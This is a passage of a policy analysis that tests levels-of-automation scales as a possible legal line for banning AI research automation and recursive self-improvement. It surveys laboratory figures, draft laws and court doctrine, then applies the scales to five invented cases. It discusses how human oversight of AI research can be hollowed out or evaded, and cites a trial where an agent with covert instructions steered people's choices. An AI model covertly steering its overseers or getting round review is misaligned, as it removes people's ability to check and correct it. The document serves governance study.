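# Levels-of-automation scales as a legal test for AI research automation

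## AI help with machine learning research, and what a legal ban would need

A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a task, on a scale from all human to all machine. Specialists in human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, have used such scales since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later authors adapted the idea to cars, AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps) and scientific research.

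Levels-of-automation scales could have a legal use in regulating AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI systems. Carried far enough, this automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build their own more capable successors. Several proposals would forbid AI systems from improving AI without enough human involvement, and such a ban needs a way to define how much is enough. A law could pick a level on a scale and ban everything above it. But engineers wrote these scales to help them design machines, and a scale can serve that purpose even if its users disagree about how to classify an occasional case. A criminal statute leaves less room for such disagreement.

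### One project, step by step

In an ordinary project at a laboratory that trains large language models, a researcher notices that the current model makes mistakes in long arithmetic problems, and she suspects that its training data contain too few worked solutions. Choosing to pursue that question over others is already a research decision. She then designs an experiment that trains several small models, differing only in the share of worked solutions in their training data (none, 5%, 10%), and fixes in advance the test that will compare them. She writes the code that prepares the data and launches the training, runs it across many chips, and watches for crashes. To interpret the results, she checks whether a gain of two points exceeds the noise between identical runs, and whether some test questions leaked into the training data. Finally, somebody decides whether to use the new data to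 train the next large model, which may then write the code for the following round of research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work in much the same way in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They point out that automation comes in degrees, from using AI to suggest hypotheses up to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

At the leading laboratories, AI does most of the work in the middle of this sequence and rather less at the two ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually full account of its practice in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure had passed 90% by November. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and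 asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can do that part of research.

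In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment themselves. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production scale.

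Anthropic says people are still better than AI at judging what to do next in research, though their advantage may be shrinking. The company collected 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's step to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement and used another Claude as the judge. The results are therefore better evidence that the models are improving than that they match human researchers.

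Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making. They think companies are close to handing execution over to AI completely. Review is also shifting to AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has shifted least. People still set the broad directions and approve the large training runs and releases, although Anthropic now rates Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

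Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies, each using its own metrics, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has provided an outside check, but only on pace. It concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Sceptics objected, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* recounts, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence and that its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' capabilities. People take part in almost all of this research in some way, so the phrase "with human involvement" excludes very little until a law defines it.

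### The wording of the proposals

The earliest widely known attempt came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which participants agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, states that no AI system "should be able to" replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the limit can't be avoided by arguing that a successor is a different system.

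The wording of the Beijing condition raises several difficulties. "Explicit" seems to rule out consent by silence. "Assistance" requires a person to contribute to the work as well as permit it, but it is unclear how much. Someone who types one sentence and comes back a week later has arguably assisted. "Should be able to" refers to capability, or what a system could do unaided, whereas "approval" concerns autonomy, or what people allow it to do unaided in a given arrangement. If a model could build its successor alone but its owners never let it, they would have crossed the red line on the capability reading but not on the autonomy reading.

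The 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* would permit no AI research automation, so it does not have to decide how much to allow. Its first safety condition is "No AIs improving AIs"; the others concern AIs that can break out of their environment, "unbounded" AIs, and a cap on general intelligence. The blogger starship006 (2024) objected that the conditions would require large sacrifices and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. A commenter in the online discussion of the plan argued that a ban on AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to implement or, once softened, too weak to be useful. One of the plan's authors replied that the policy enforcing the condition included a worked-out definition. That reply addresses the right issue, because the effect of the ban depends on the definition. Read literally, the condition would forbid a practice that is already years old. John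 Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement whose parties would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. These limits depend on the size and subject of the work, so the drafters had little need to grade how many humans take part in it.

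Only some of the texts American politicians produced in 2026 would prohibit anything. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a Human Control Over AI Act in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relies on press reports of Khanna's summary, as it was written before the bill itself was available. According to that summary, the law would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards would face criminal penalties. The ban's scope depends on the term "recursively self-improve", which companies define differently. The Los Angeles Times found that some apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to AI that works toward that goal fully autonomously. All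 current practice meets the broader definition but not the narrower one.

Anthropic's chief executive made the distinction at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he separates AI as an aid to development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human participation. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During this period, a laboratory could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him describing this as a speed limit "to make sure humans stay in the loop". However, the rule would depend on the model's capability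 and the time elapsed, without measuring human involvement, so it would apparently apply to a researcher taking code suggestions from the new model as well as to a fleet of agents.

Rep. Greg Casar has said Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would ban by their capability. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had staff and rules in place, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both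 chambers have sent the bill to committee. Under its text, a laboratory would get no legal advantage from keeping a human involved at every step.

Rep. George Whitesides's bill of August 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), mentions human involvement but bans no research. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* entry gives its number as H.R. 10180. The bill concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests frontier models before release. The institute's director could sign such an agreement only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. The information might include the developer's own metrics, an estimate of how far AI did the work "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability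 to do AI research autonomously. A developer that signed no agreement would not have to disclose anything under the bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nobody has yet prohibited using AI in this way, but the bill would give lawmakers figures on it, though it is uncertain how comparable they would be.

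### Four tests for a legal line

If a legislature wanted to prohibit AI research above some level of automation, four tests would help determine whether a given classification could support the ban.

Agreement requires that independent classifiers, given the same facts, reach the same level. Vague terms can prevent this, and so can differences over what to classify. Pistillo and colleagues observe that people may, on average, remain marginally involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research, meaning a connected series of tasks from choosing a question to acting on the answer. That line would then be a closed loop, in which one round starts the next without a human decision. Two inspectors could both apply the scale faithfully and report different levels because one graded the company and the other graded the line.

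Fair notice requires that a laboratory can tell its level of automation before it acts. This is difficult because the level often depends on what people do later. If someone is supposed to review a summary on Friday, for example, the laboratory won't know until Friday whether the work received human review. Whitesides's estimate of work "without human review" covers work already done, so it suits monitoring but would be a poor basis for a prohibition.

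To resist evasion, a scale should not assign a different level because of a nominal change, such as adding an approval button that a manager clicks without reading. Even conscientious approval may add little. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. As a check, they propose planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override. This would be a good measure, but it would make it hard to give laboratories notice of their level, because the results come in after the work has started. The formal features that a laboratory can check in advance, such as a sign-off box on a form, are also the easiest to fake, so a scale that relies on them will tend to give clear notice but be easier to evade.

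A legal line fits if what lies above it is more dangerous than what lies below it, but danger does not depend on autonomy alone. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent assigned to make code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new model architectures. A laboratory could leave both to work unsupervised for a week. The chip-code agent can only affect how efficiently models run, while the automated researcher could shape how the company trains and tests its next model. They would therefore measure an agent's permissions and computing budget alongside its level of automation.

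Danger does not have to rise steadily with automation. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. More automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check and by leaving them without the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave extensive logs and can help with checking. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, but warns that fear of recursion is leading toward policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as pathological. Although the warning comes from an interested party, it identifies a real problem, because a threshold low enough to cover everyone would not help a regulator identify who is dangerous.

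### Notice, vagueness and the choice between rules and standards

Notice is the only one of the four tests that courts already enforce explicitly. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine, part of the constitutional guarantee of due process, voids a penal law that ordinary people cannot understand. In the classic case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), Oklahoma had required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" or face criminal penalties, but contractors could not tell which rate or how large a locality the legislature meant. The Supreme Court condemned any law so vague that people must "necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Having to guess is a failure of notice, and differing over application is a failure of agreement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing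 clause about crimes that pose a "serious potential risk" of injury, and treated its own repeated failure to settle on how to apply the clause as a sign that it was hopelessly vague.

AI companies could not count on as much protection from vague laws as a private citizen, though. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask an agency what it means. The Court tolerates less vagueness when the penalties are criminal, and a requirement that the offender acted knowingly can make up for some of it. So the rest of the statute matters nearly as much as the level of automation it names. A fine that followed a warning from an agency that answers questions could rest on a vaguer scale than a prison term could.

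European courts reach similar results through the principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to foresee the legal consequences of what they do. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) that a law must be precise enough for citizens to regulate their conduct, with appropriate advice if needed. The court does not require absolute certainty, and in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) it expected professionals to take special care in judging the risks of their trade. In *Intertanko* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument that "serious negligence", in a directive on pollution from ships, was too uncertain to support penalties, largely because the concept was already well established in national legal systems. That reasoning would support a ban on "negligent" AI research more than a ban on "highly autonomous"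 AI research, because the second term has hardly any case law behind it.

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes its content in advance ("do not exceed 55 miles an hour"), and a standard, which leaves the content to whoever judges the conduct afterwards ("do not drive unreasonably fast"). Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*, that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are the better choice where the same conduct recurs often. Research by AI agents recurs constantly, which favours a rule: Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. But rules become outdated, and one written for the coding assistants of 2024 would have missed most of what laboratories do now. Rules also encourage people to go right up to the limit. A level of automation looks like a rule because it has a number, but if its definition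 depends on words such as "close" direction or "meaningful" supervision, it is a standard, and whoever applies it will have to use judgement.

### Five invented cases

The four tests need facts to work on. The following five arrangements are invented, and none of them describes a real laboratory.

1. **Code suggestions.** A researcher writes training code while an AI system proposes lines. She accepts or rejects each suggestion.
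2. **Settings search.** A conventional program, with no AI model in it, tries 1,000 combinations of training settings within limits that a person fixed, and returns the best.
3. **One-sentence goal.** An agent receives a goal of one sentence and runs a week of experiments. A researcher then reads a summary and sets the next goal.
4. **Veto window.** Agents propose, test and merge changes to a training pipeline. A manager has 24 hours to veto a batch of 200.
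5. **Self-succession.** A system trains, evaluates and promotes its own successor. People can only switch it off.

The settings search is a hard case for any scale that counts decisions. The program makes a thousand choices with nobody watching, compared with perhaps a few dozen in the code suggestions, yet laboratories have run such searches for many years without alarm. In the one-sentence goal, a person still decides what happens next, but may be relying on an account the agent wrote. The veto window leaves formal authority with a human but takes away the time to use it. A manager who reviewed changes around the clock would have 7.2 minutes for each, and one who worked eight hours a day would have 2.4. Self-succession should be easy to classify, and a scale that doesn't classify it clearly is of little use to anyone drafting a ban.

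The proposals that would prohibit something sort the cases differently, as this reading of their literal words shows.

| Case | IDAIS: "explicit human approval and assistance" | *A Narrow Path*: "No AIs improving AIs" | Khanna's summary, as Stan reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, unless any AI contribution counts as self-improvement |
| Settings search | Allowed | Allowed, if a conventional program is not an AI | Allowed |
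| One-sentence goal | Unclear: a goal may or may not be "assistance" | Banned | Unclear |
| Veto window | Probably banned, since silence is not "explicit" | Banned | Unclear |
| Self-succession | Banned | Banned | Banned |

All three give the same result for self-succession, which no laboratory has disclosed doing. They give different results for the one-sentence goal, and Anthropic's weak-supervision project, for which people supplied the problem and the rubric, is close to that case. The veto window also shows that a small change can move an arrangement across a line. If the laboratory replaces the manager's veto with an "approve all" button, the approval becomes explicit and the Beijing wording no longer clearly forbids the arrangement, even though she still has 24 hours to read 200 changes.

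## The Sheridan–Verplank scale of ten levels

The oldest of the scales comes from work on the sea floor. In the 1970s divers were approaching the limits of safe depth, and the main alternative was a teleoperator, a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Operators struggled because muddy water hid the work from the cameras, signals arrived late, and the arms were clumsier than human hands. Engineers could not yet build a robot that did varied jobs alone, so some favoured supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed.

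Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people could control these machines at different degrees of automation. In a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan recalls that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not.

The ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a single decision. As the level rises, the computer first helps find the options, then chooses among them, then acts without approval, and finally no longer has to report what it did. Sheridan shortened the descriptions in his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reprinted the shorter version almost unchanged in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases both.

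| Level | 1978 wording | 1992 and 2000 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes the whole decision, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
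| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, and must tell the person afterwards | The same |
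| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked | The same |
| 9 | The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, gives the title of the 2000 version as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection" in a report on aviation. The scale therefore covers choosing and acting, and the 2000 paper grades the gathering and interpreting of information separately.

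### Changes in the wording

Levels 5, 7, 8 and 9 kept their meaning between the versions, but several others changed. Suppose a researcher designs an experiment by herself and submits it to a computing cluster. She is at level 1 in the 1978 wording, under which the computer can carry out her decision. In the 2000 wording she has no obvious level, because level 1 requires her to take every action herself and level 2 requires the computer to offer her options. A tool that lists several options and recommends one is at level 3 in the 1978 version and level 4 in the 2000 version.

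The change at level 6 would matter most to a legislature. If the computer must give notice "in plenty of time to stop it", a system whose warning comes too late to use is at level 7, but a ten-second window is enough for level 6 if the computer need only allow "a restricted time to veto".

The wording of level 10 also changed. A system that decided by itself to train a successor, but always obeyed an off switch, would be at level 10 under the 1978 wording. Under the later wording, its developer could argue for a lower level because the system doesn't entirely ignore people.

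The numbering also differs between versions. Sheridan's 2002 book *Humans and Automation* has eight levels, with approval at level 4 and the veto at level 5. A law that forbade anything "above level 5" would allow a veto window under that list and forbid it under the other two. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares many more taxonomies, dating back to the late 1950s. A statute would have to include the wording of the levels it uses, because a reference to "the Sheridan scale" would leave a court to choose between versions.

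### Approval before action and the veto window

The sharpest boundary on the scale lies between levels 5 and 6. At both levels the computer has chosen an action and a person can stop it. If the person does nothing, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The phrase "explicit human approval" in the Beijing statement marks the same boundary.

An inspector can check which side of this line an arrangement falls on by leaving a request unanswered and seeing whether the software proceeds. She does not need to assess anyone's attention or competence. The laboratory can run the same check before a project starts, so it has good notice of its level. If a manager is asleep or overworked, unreviewed changes pile up at level 5 but enter the training pipeline at level 6. A laboratory would want to avoid level 5 mainly because the research has to wait for people.

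Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no chance of a veto. They meant it for emergencies, when waiting is dangerous but so is surprising the operator. An announcement followed by a very short veto window counts as level 6 in the 2000 wording but hardly differs from 6.5 in practice, so somebody can still blur the line between having a veto and having none.

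### The five cases on the scale

To grade any of the five research arrangements, we first have to choose a decision to grade. The next table uses the 2000 wording to grade two decisions for each arrangement, one routine and one larger.

| Case | Routine decision | Larger decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Whether to add a line: 5, because the line enters the code only if she accepts it | What the code is for: 1 |
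| Settings search | Which combination to try next: 7 if the program reports every trial, 8 if it only keeps a log | Whether to use the best combination: 4, because the program returns one and she can ignore it |
| One-sentence goal | Which experiment to run: 7 if the summary covers every experiment, 8 if she must ask for the rest, 9 if the agent chooses what to mention | What to aim for next: 1, or 4 if the summary recommends a goal |
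| Veto window | Whether to merge a change: 6, because the change goes in unless the manager objects | What the agents should work on: unclear, because the facts don't include who decides it |
| Self-succession | How to train the successor: 7 to 10, depending on what the system reports | Whether to promote the successor: 7 to 10, for the same reason |

The code suggestions and the veto window are one level apart on the scale. The trials in the settings search are at level 7 or 8, above the veto window and possibly at the same level as self-succession, so a law that limited every decision to level 6 would ban a routine practice.

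Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, has criticised the ten levels for making computer autonomy the goal. Shneiderman (2020) proposes measuring automation and human control separately, so that a system can score high on both. The settings search would score high on both, because a person has fixed the limits and knows roughly what the program will do inside them. Self-succession combines high automation with very little human control. The ten-level scale can give both cases the same level.

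A developer could also argue that self-succession belongs below the top of the scale. People can switch the system off, so if it gave ten minutes' notice before promoting its successor, the developer could describe the off switch as a veto. The 2000 wording would then put self-succession at level 6, the same level as the manager who has 24 hours. The 1978 wording probably would not, because ten minutes is not plenty of time to judge a new model.

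### Decisions inside decisions

The gap between the two columns for the one-sentence goal also occurs outside AI. Around 1978, a student in the MIT laboratory where Sheridan worked was building a computer-controlled arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded some positions, set a force limit and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met more resistance than the limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned again. The operator's decision to remove the nut was at level 1, while the computer's decisions about whether to continue after each half turn were at level 7 or higher.

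Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew arrangements of this kind as two nested loops. The computer closes the inner loop by acting on the machinery and reading the result. The person closes the outer loop by giving the computer orders and reading its displays, and may supervise many inner loops at once. The ten levels can grade a decision in either loop, but the scale has no method for combining those grades into one for the whole arrangement.

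A week of research by an agent might involve one goal and fifty experiments, each with dozens of choices about data, code and what to do after a failure. The researcher sets the goal at level 1, while the agent makes the other decisions at levels 7 to 9. Inspectors could therefore rate the same week at opposite ends of the scale, depending on which decisions they grade. Human-factors specialists have not agreed on what unit to grade either. *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task* finds that some scales grade a whole system task, others a single interaction between the person and the machine, and others the moment when the person takes over.

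Simple ways of combining the grades fail. If the law used the highest level of any decision, it would ban machine learning itself, because a training program adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) many thousands of times without human approval. If it used the lowest level, it would allow almost everything, because somebody nearly always makes at least one decision unaided. An average would require agreement on how many decisions there were. It would also treat the levels as quantities, but they are only ranks, and the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9.

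### Grading only the most important decision

A more promising fix is to grade only the most important decision. In self-succession, that is presumably the decision to promote the successor, which the system makes alone. The classification then matches most people's view of the case.

However, someone has to pick which decision to rate. An accused laboratory would pick the one-sentence goal, and so report level 1 for a week of experiments that nobody supervised. An inspector worried about the agent's changes to the training code would pick one of those changes and might report level 9. A decision's importance may also become clear only later, for instance if a small change to how a program filters training data turns out to explain most of the next model's gains.

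The legislature could choose the decision itself, for example by requiring a person to approve the start of any large training run. Inspectors would then agree much more often, and laboratories would know what to do. But laboratories would also know which decision to leave to a person while automating everything that leads up to it. By the time the request reached the manager, agents might already have chosen the data, designed the tests and written the summary she relied on. Her approval would be at level 5, the same as a researcher's acceptance of one line of code. The level doesn't depend on whether people in her position really judge what they approve, which is a question for experiments.

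Batches of changes cause a related problem. A veto over one change and a veto over 200 are both at level 6 in the 2000 wording, which doesn't account for the number of actions a veto covers. The 1978 wording could separate them, because 24 hours may be plenty of time to examine one change and too little for 200. But someone would then have to decide how much time is plenty, which would depend on how complicated the changes were. In legal terms, the 1978 wording makes level 6 a standard, while the 2000 wording is closer to a rule.

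The terms of the veto also matter. If the manager can only reject the whole batch, she must give up 199 other changes to stop one bad one, and she will presumably hesitate more. If the laboratory instead sends 200 separate notices, each with its own 24 hours, every change taken alone has a generous veto window, but the manager has as much to read as before.

### Sheridan's later view of the scale

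Critics complained that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that he and Verplank never intended it to, and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes a 2018 commentary in which Sheridan wrote that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He also cited the driving levels adopted by the US road-safety regulator as a key example of levels that did not suit their context. Canellas and Haga read his objection as also covering the use of levels for classification and communication, which is closer to what a statute would need. They were arguing against the driving levels, so they had reason to choose his strongest remarks.

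Sheridan's disclaimer fits the 1978 list better than it fits his later co-written work. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, presented their model as an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Sheridan also co-wrote a report on military networks with Cummings and Mitchell, which lists choosing an appropriate level of automation among ten challenges that could seriously affect operators' performance. None of this work was about proving which level someone else had used, as a prosecutor would have to do.

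### Results on the four tests

The scale produces good agreement between graders once someone has fixed the wording and chosen which decision to grade. Telling approval from veto is then nearly mechanical. Agreement is poor for a whole project, as in the one-sentence goal example, where the levels range from 1 to 9.

A laboratory has good notice of the grade up to level 6, because it sets the approval rule before work begins. Notice is worse from level 7 to level 9, where the grade depends on what the computer reports. If an agent writes its own summary, the laboratory may learn only afterwards, or never, that the agent left something out.

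The scale is easy to evade. Adding an "approve all" button moves a system with a veto window from level 6 to level 5, and adding a short countdown could bring self-succession down to level 6.

The scale does worst on fit. A statute that banned everything above level 5 would ban the settings search along with self-succession, unless it named the decisions it covered. Above level 6, the levels differ mostly in whether a human is told afterwards, which has little bearing on how dangerous a new model is.

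## The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

An inspector using the Sheridan–Verplank scale could place a week of an agent's research at level 1 or level 9, depending on which decision she graded. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages and giving each stage its own level. A system could then score high on gathering information and low on choosing what to do about it. They thought the division mattered because automation changes the work left to people and can add new work, such as coordinating with the machine.

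The stages follow a simple account of how people handle information. Information acquisition means collecting and registering data. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern automates a little of this stage, and a display that hides less important aircraft automates more, because the controller no longer sees everything the radar found. Information analysis means working out what the data imply, as a cockpit display does when it projects an aircraft's path a few minutes ahead. Decision selection means choosing among actions. It differs from analysis because it depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as on what is likely to happen. Action implementation means carrying out the choice. A photocopier that sorts and staples automates more of this stage than one that only copies.

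The ten numbered levels apply only to decision selection. For the other stages, the 2000 paper describes a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, with examples but no numbered steps. Later writers have nevertheless used the ten numbers for every stage. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes a system that operates at level 10 when it completes an action its user has chosen, and at level 4 when it then suggests an insight from the data. The description of the system is reasonable, but a computer at level 10 ignores the person, which is nearly the opposite of carrying out the user's choice.

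### How designers choose the levels

The model is meant as a design procedure. A designer picks the stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then asks how the automation will affect its operators' workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), and whether they will lose skills or become complacent about a machine that usually works. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision or action would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation of the information stages, but only moderate automation of decisions where a mistake could be disastrous.

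A legislature would care most about how much harm a mistake could do, but in the model that is a reason for choosing a level, not part of the level. In the settings search, a mistake wastes some computing. In self-succession, it could produce a more capable system that nobody understands. Both arrangements can have the same level at the action stage, so a statute that copied the levels without the criteria would leave out the designers' main reason for caution. The criteria are hard to turn into a fixed legal threshold because they depend on how a particular team behaves, and a designer can test the team and revise the levels.

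### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides the work into a different set of four functions: monitoring (scanning displays to learn the state of the system), generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Automation had usually meant giving each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine, and Endsley and Kaber wanted levels in between that would keep operators involved. Each level assigns every function to the person, the computer or both. The ten combinations below come from *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997).

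| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
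| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy separates generating options from selecting one, while the four-stage model puts both under decision selection. The distinction matters in research. If an agent drafts fifty experiments and a scientist picks one, the agent has taken over generation but not selection. However, the taxonomy has no separate function for interpreting results, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

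The taxonomy assigns each of four functions to the person, the computer or both. This allows 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy names ten. No level covers an arrangement in which AI chooses the experiments and a person writes all the code. The order of the levels is also partly subjective. From level 7 to level 8, selecting moves from the person to the computer, but generating moves from the computer to both.

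Of the five cases, code suggestions fit level 4 quite well. The veto window fits level 9, as does the one-sentence goal if the inspector grades the week's experiments. The settings search could be at level 3, 7 or 9. If a person lists ten values for each of three settings and the program works through all 1,000 combinations, she has generated and selected the options, so the search is batch processing, level 3. If the program picks each trial based on earlier results, the search is at level 9. If the selection that counts is her choice at the end whether to use the winning combination, the search is at level 7.

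Self-succession should be at level 10. But people can switch the system off, so its developer could point out that somebody must be watching it. People and the system would then share the monitoring, and self-succession would drop to level 9, the same level as the veto window.

### The stages in a research project

The example project about arithmetic mistakes in a language model goes through the four stages twice. The researcher first sees the mistakes (acquisition), suspects that the training data have too few worked solutions (analysis), settles on an experiment (decision), and writes and runs the code (action). In the second pass, the results come in, she checks them against the noise between runs, somebody decides whether to use the new data, and the laboratory trains the next model. A year-long project might repeat the cycle dozens of times, often with several rounds under way at once.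 Several scales written for research also divide the work into stages, but these are stages of scientific work rather than of thought.

Real work doesn't always follow the four stages in order. Researchers, for example, often run an experiment first to find out what question to ask. Kaber himself later suggested that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed.

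To give each case four numbers, we need numbered steps for the three stages that lack them. One possible set is as follows.

| Number | Acquisition | Analysis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person gathers the data | A person works out what the data mean | A person does every step |
| 4 | The machine gathers the data and shows all of them | The machine calculates figures and a person interprets them | The machine does some steps |
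| 7 | The machine gathers the data and picks what to show | The machine draws conclusions and a person reads them | The machine does most steps |
| 10 | The machine gathers the data and shows nobody | The machine draws conclusions and shows nobody | The machine does every step |

Decision selection keeps the ten levels in their 2000 wording. The decision to be graded is what to do with the result of a round: whether to keep the suggested line, use the winning settings, merge the change or promote the successor. For the one-sentence goal, it also includes what to aim for next.

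| Case | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Most disputable entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Action: 10 if it includes the training run that the code launches |
| Settings search | 7 | 7 | 4 | 10 | Analysis: 4 if ranking trials by score is only calculation |
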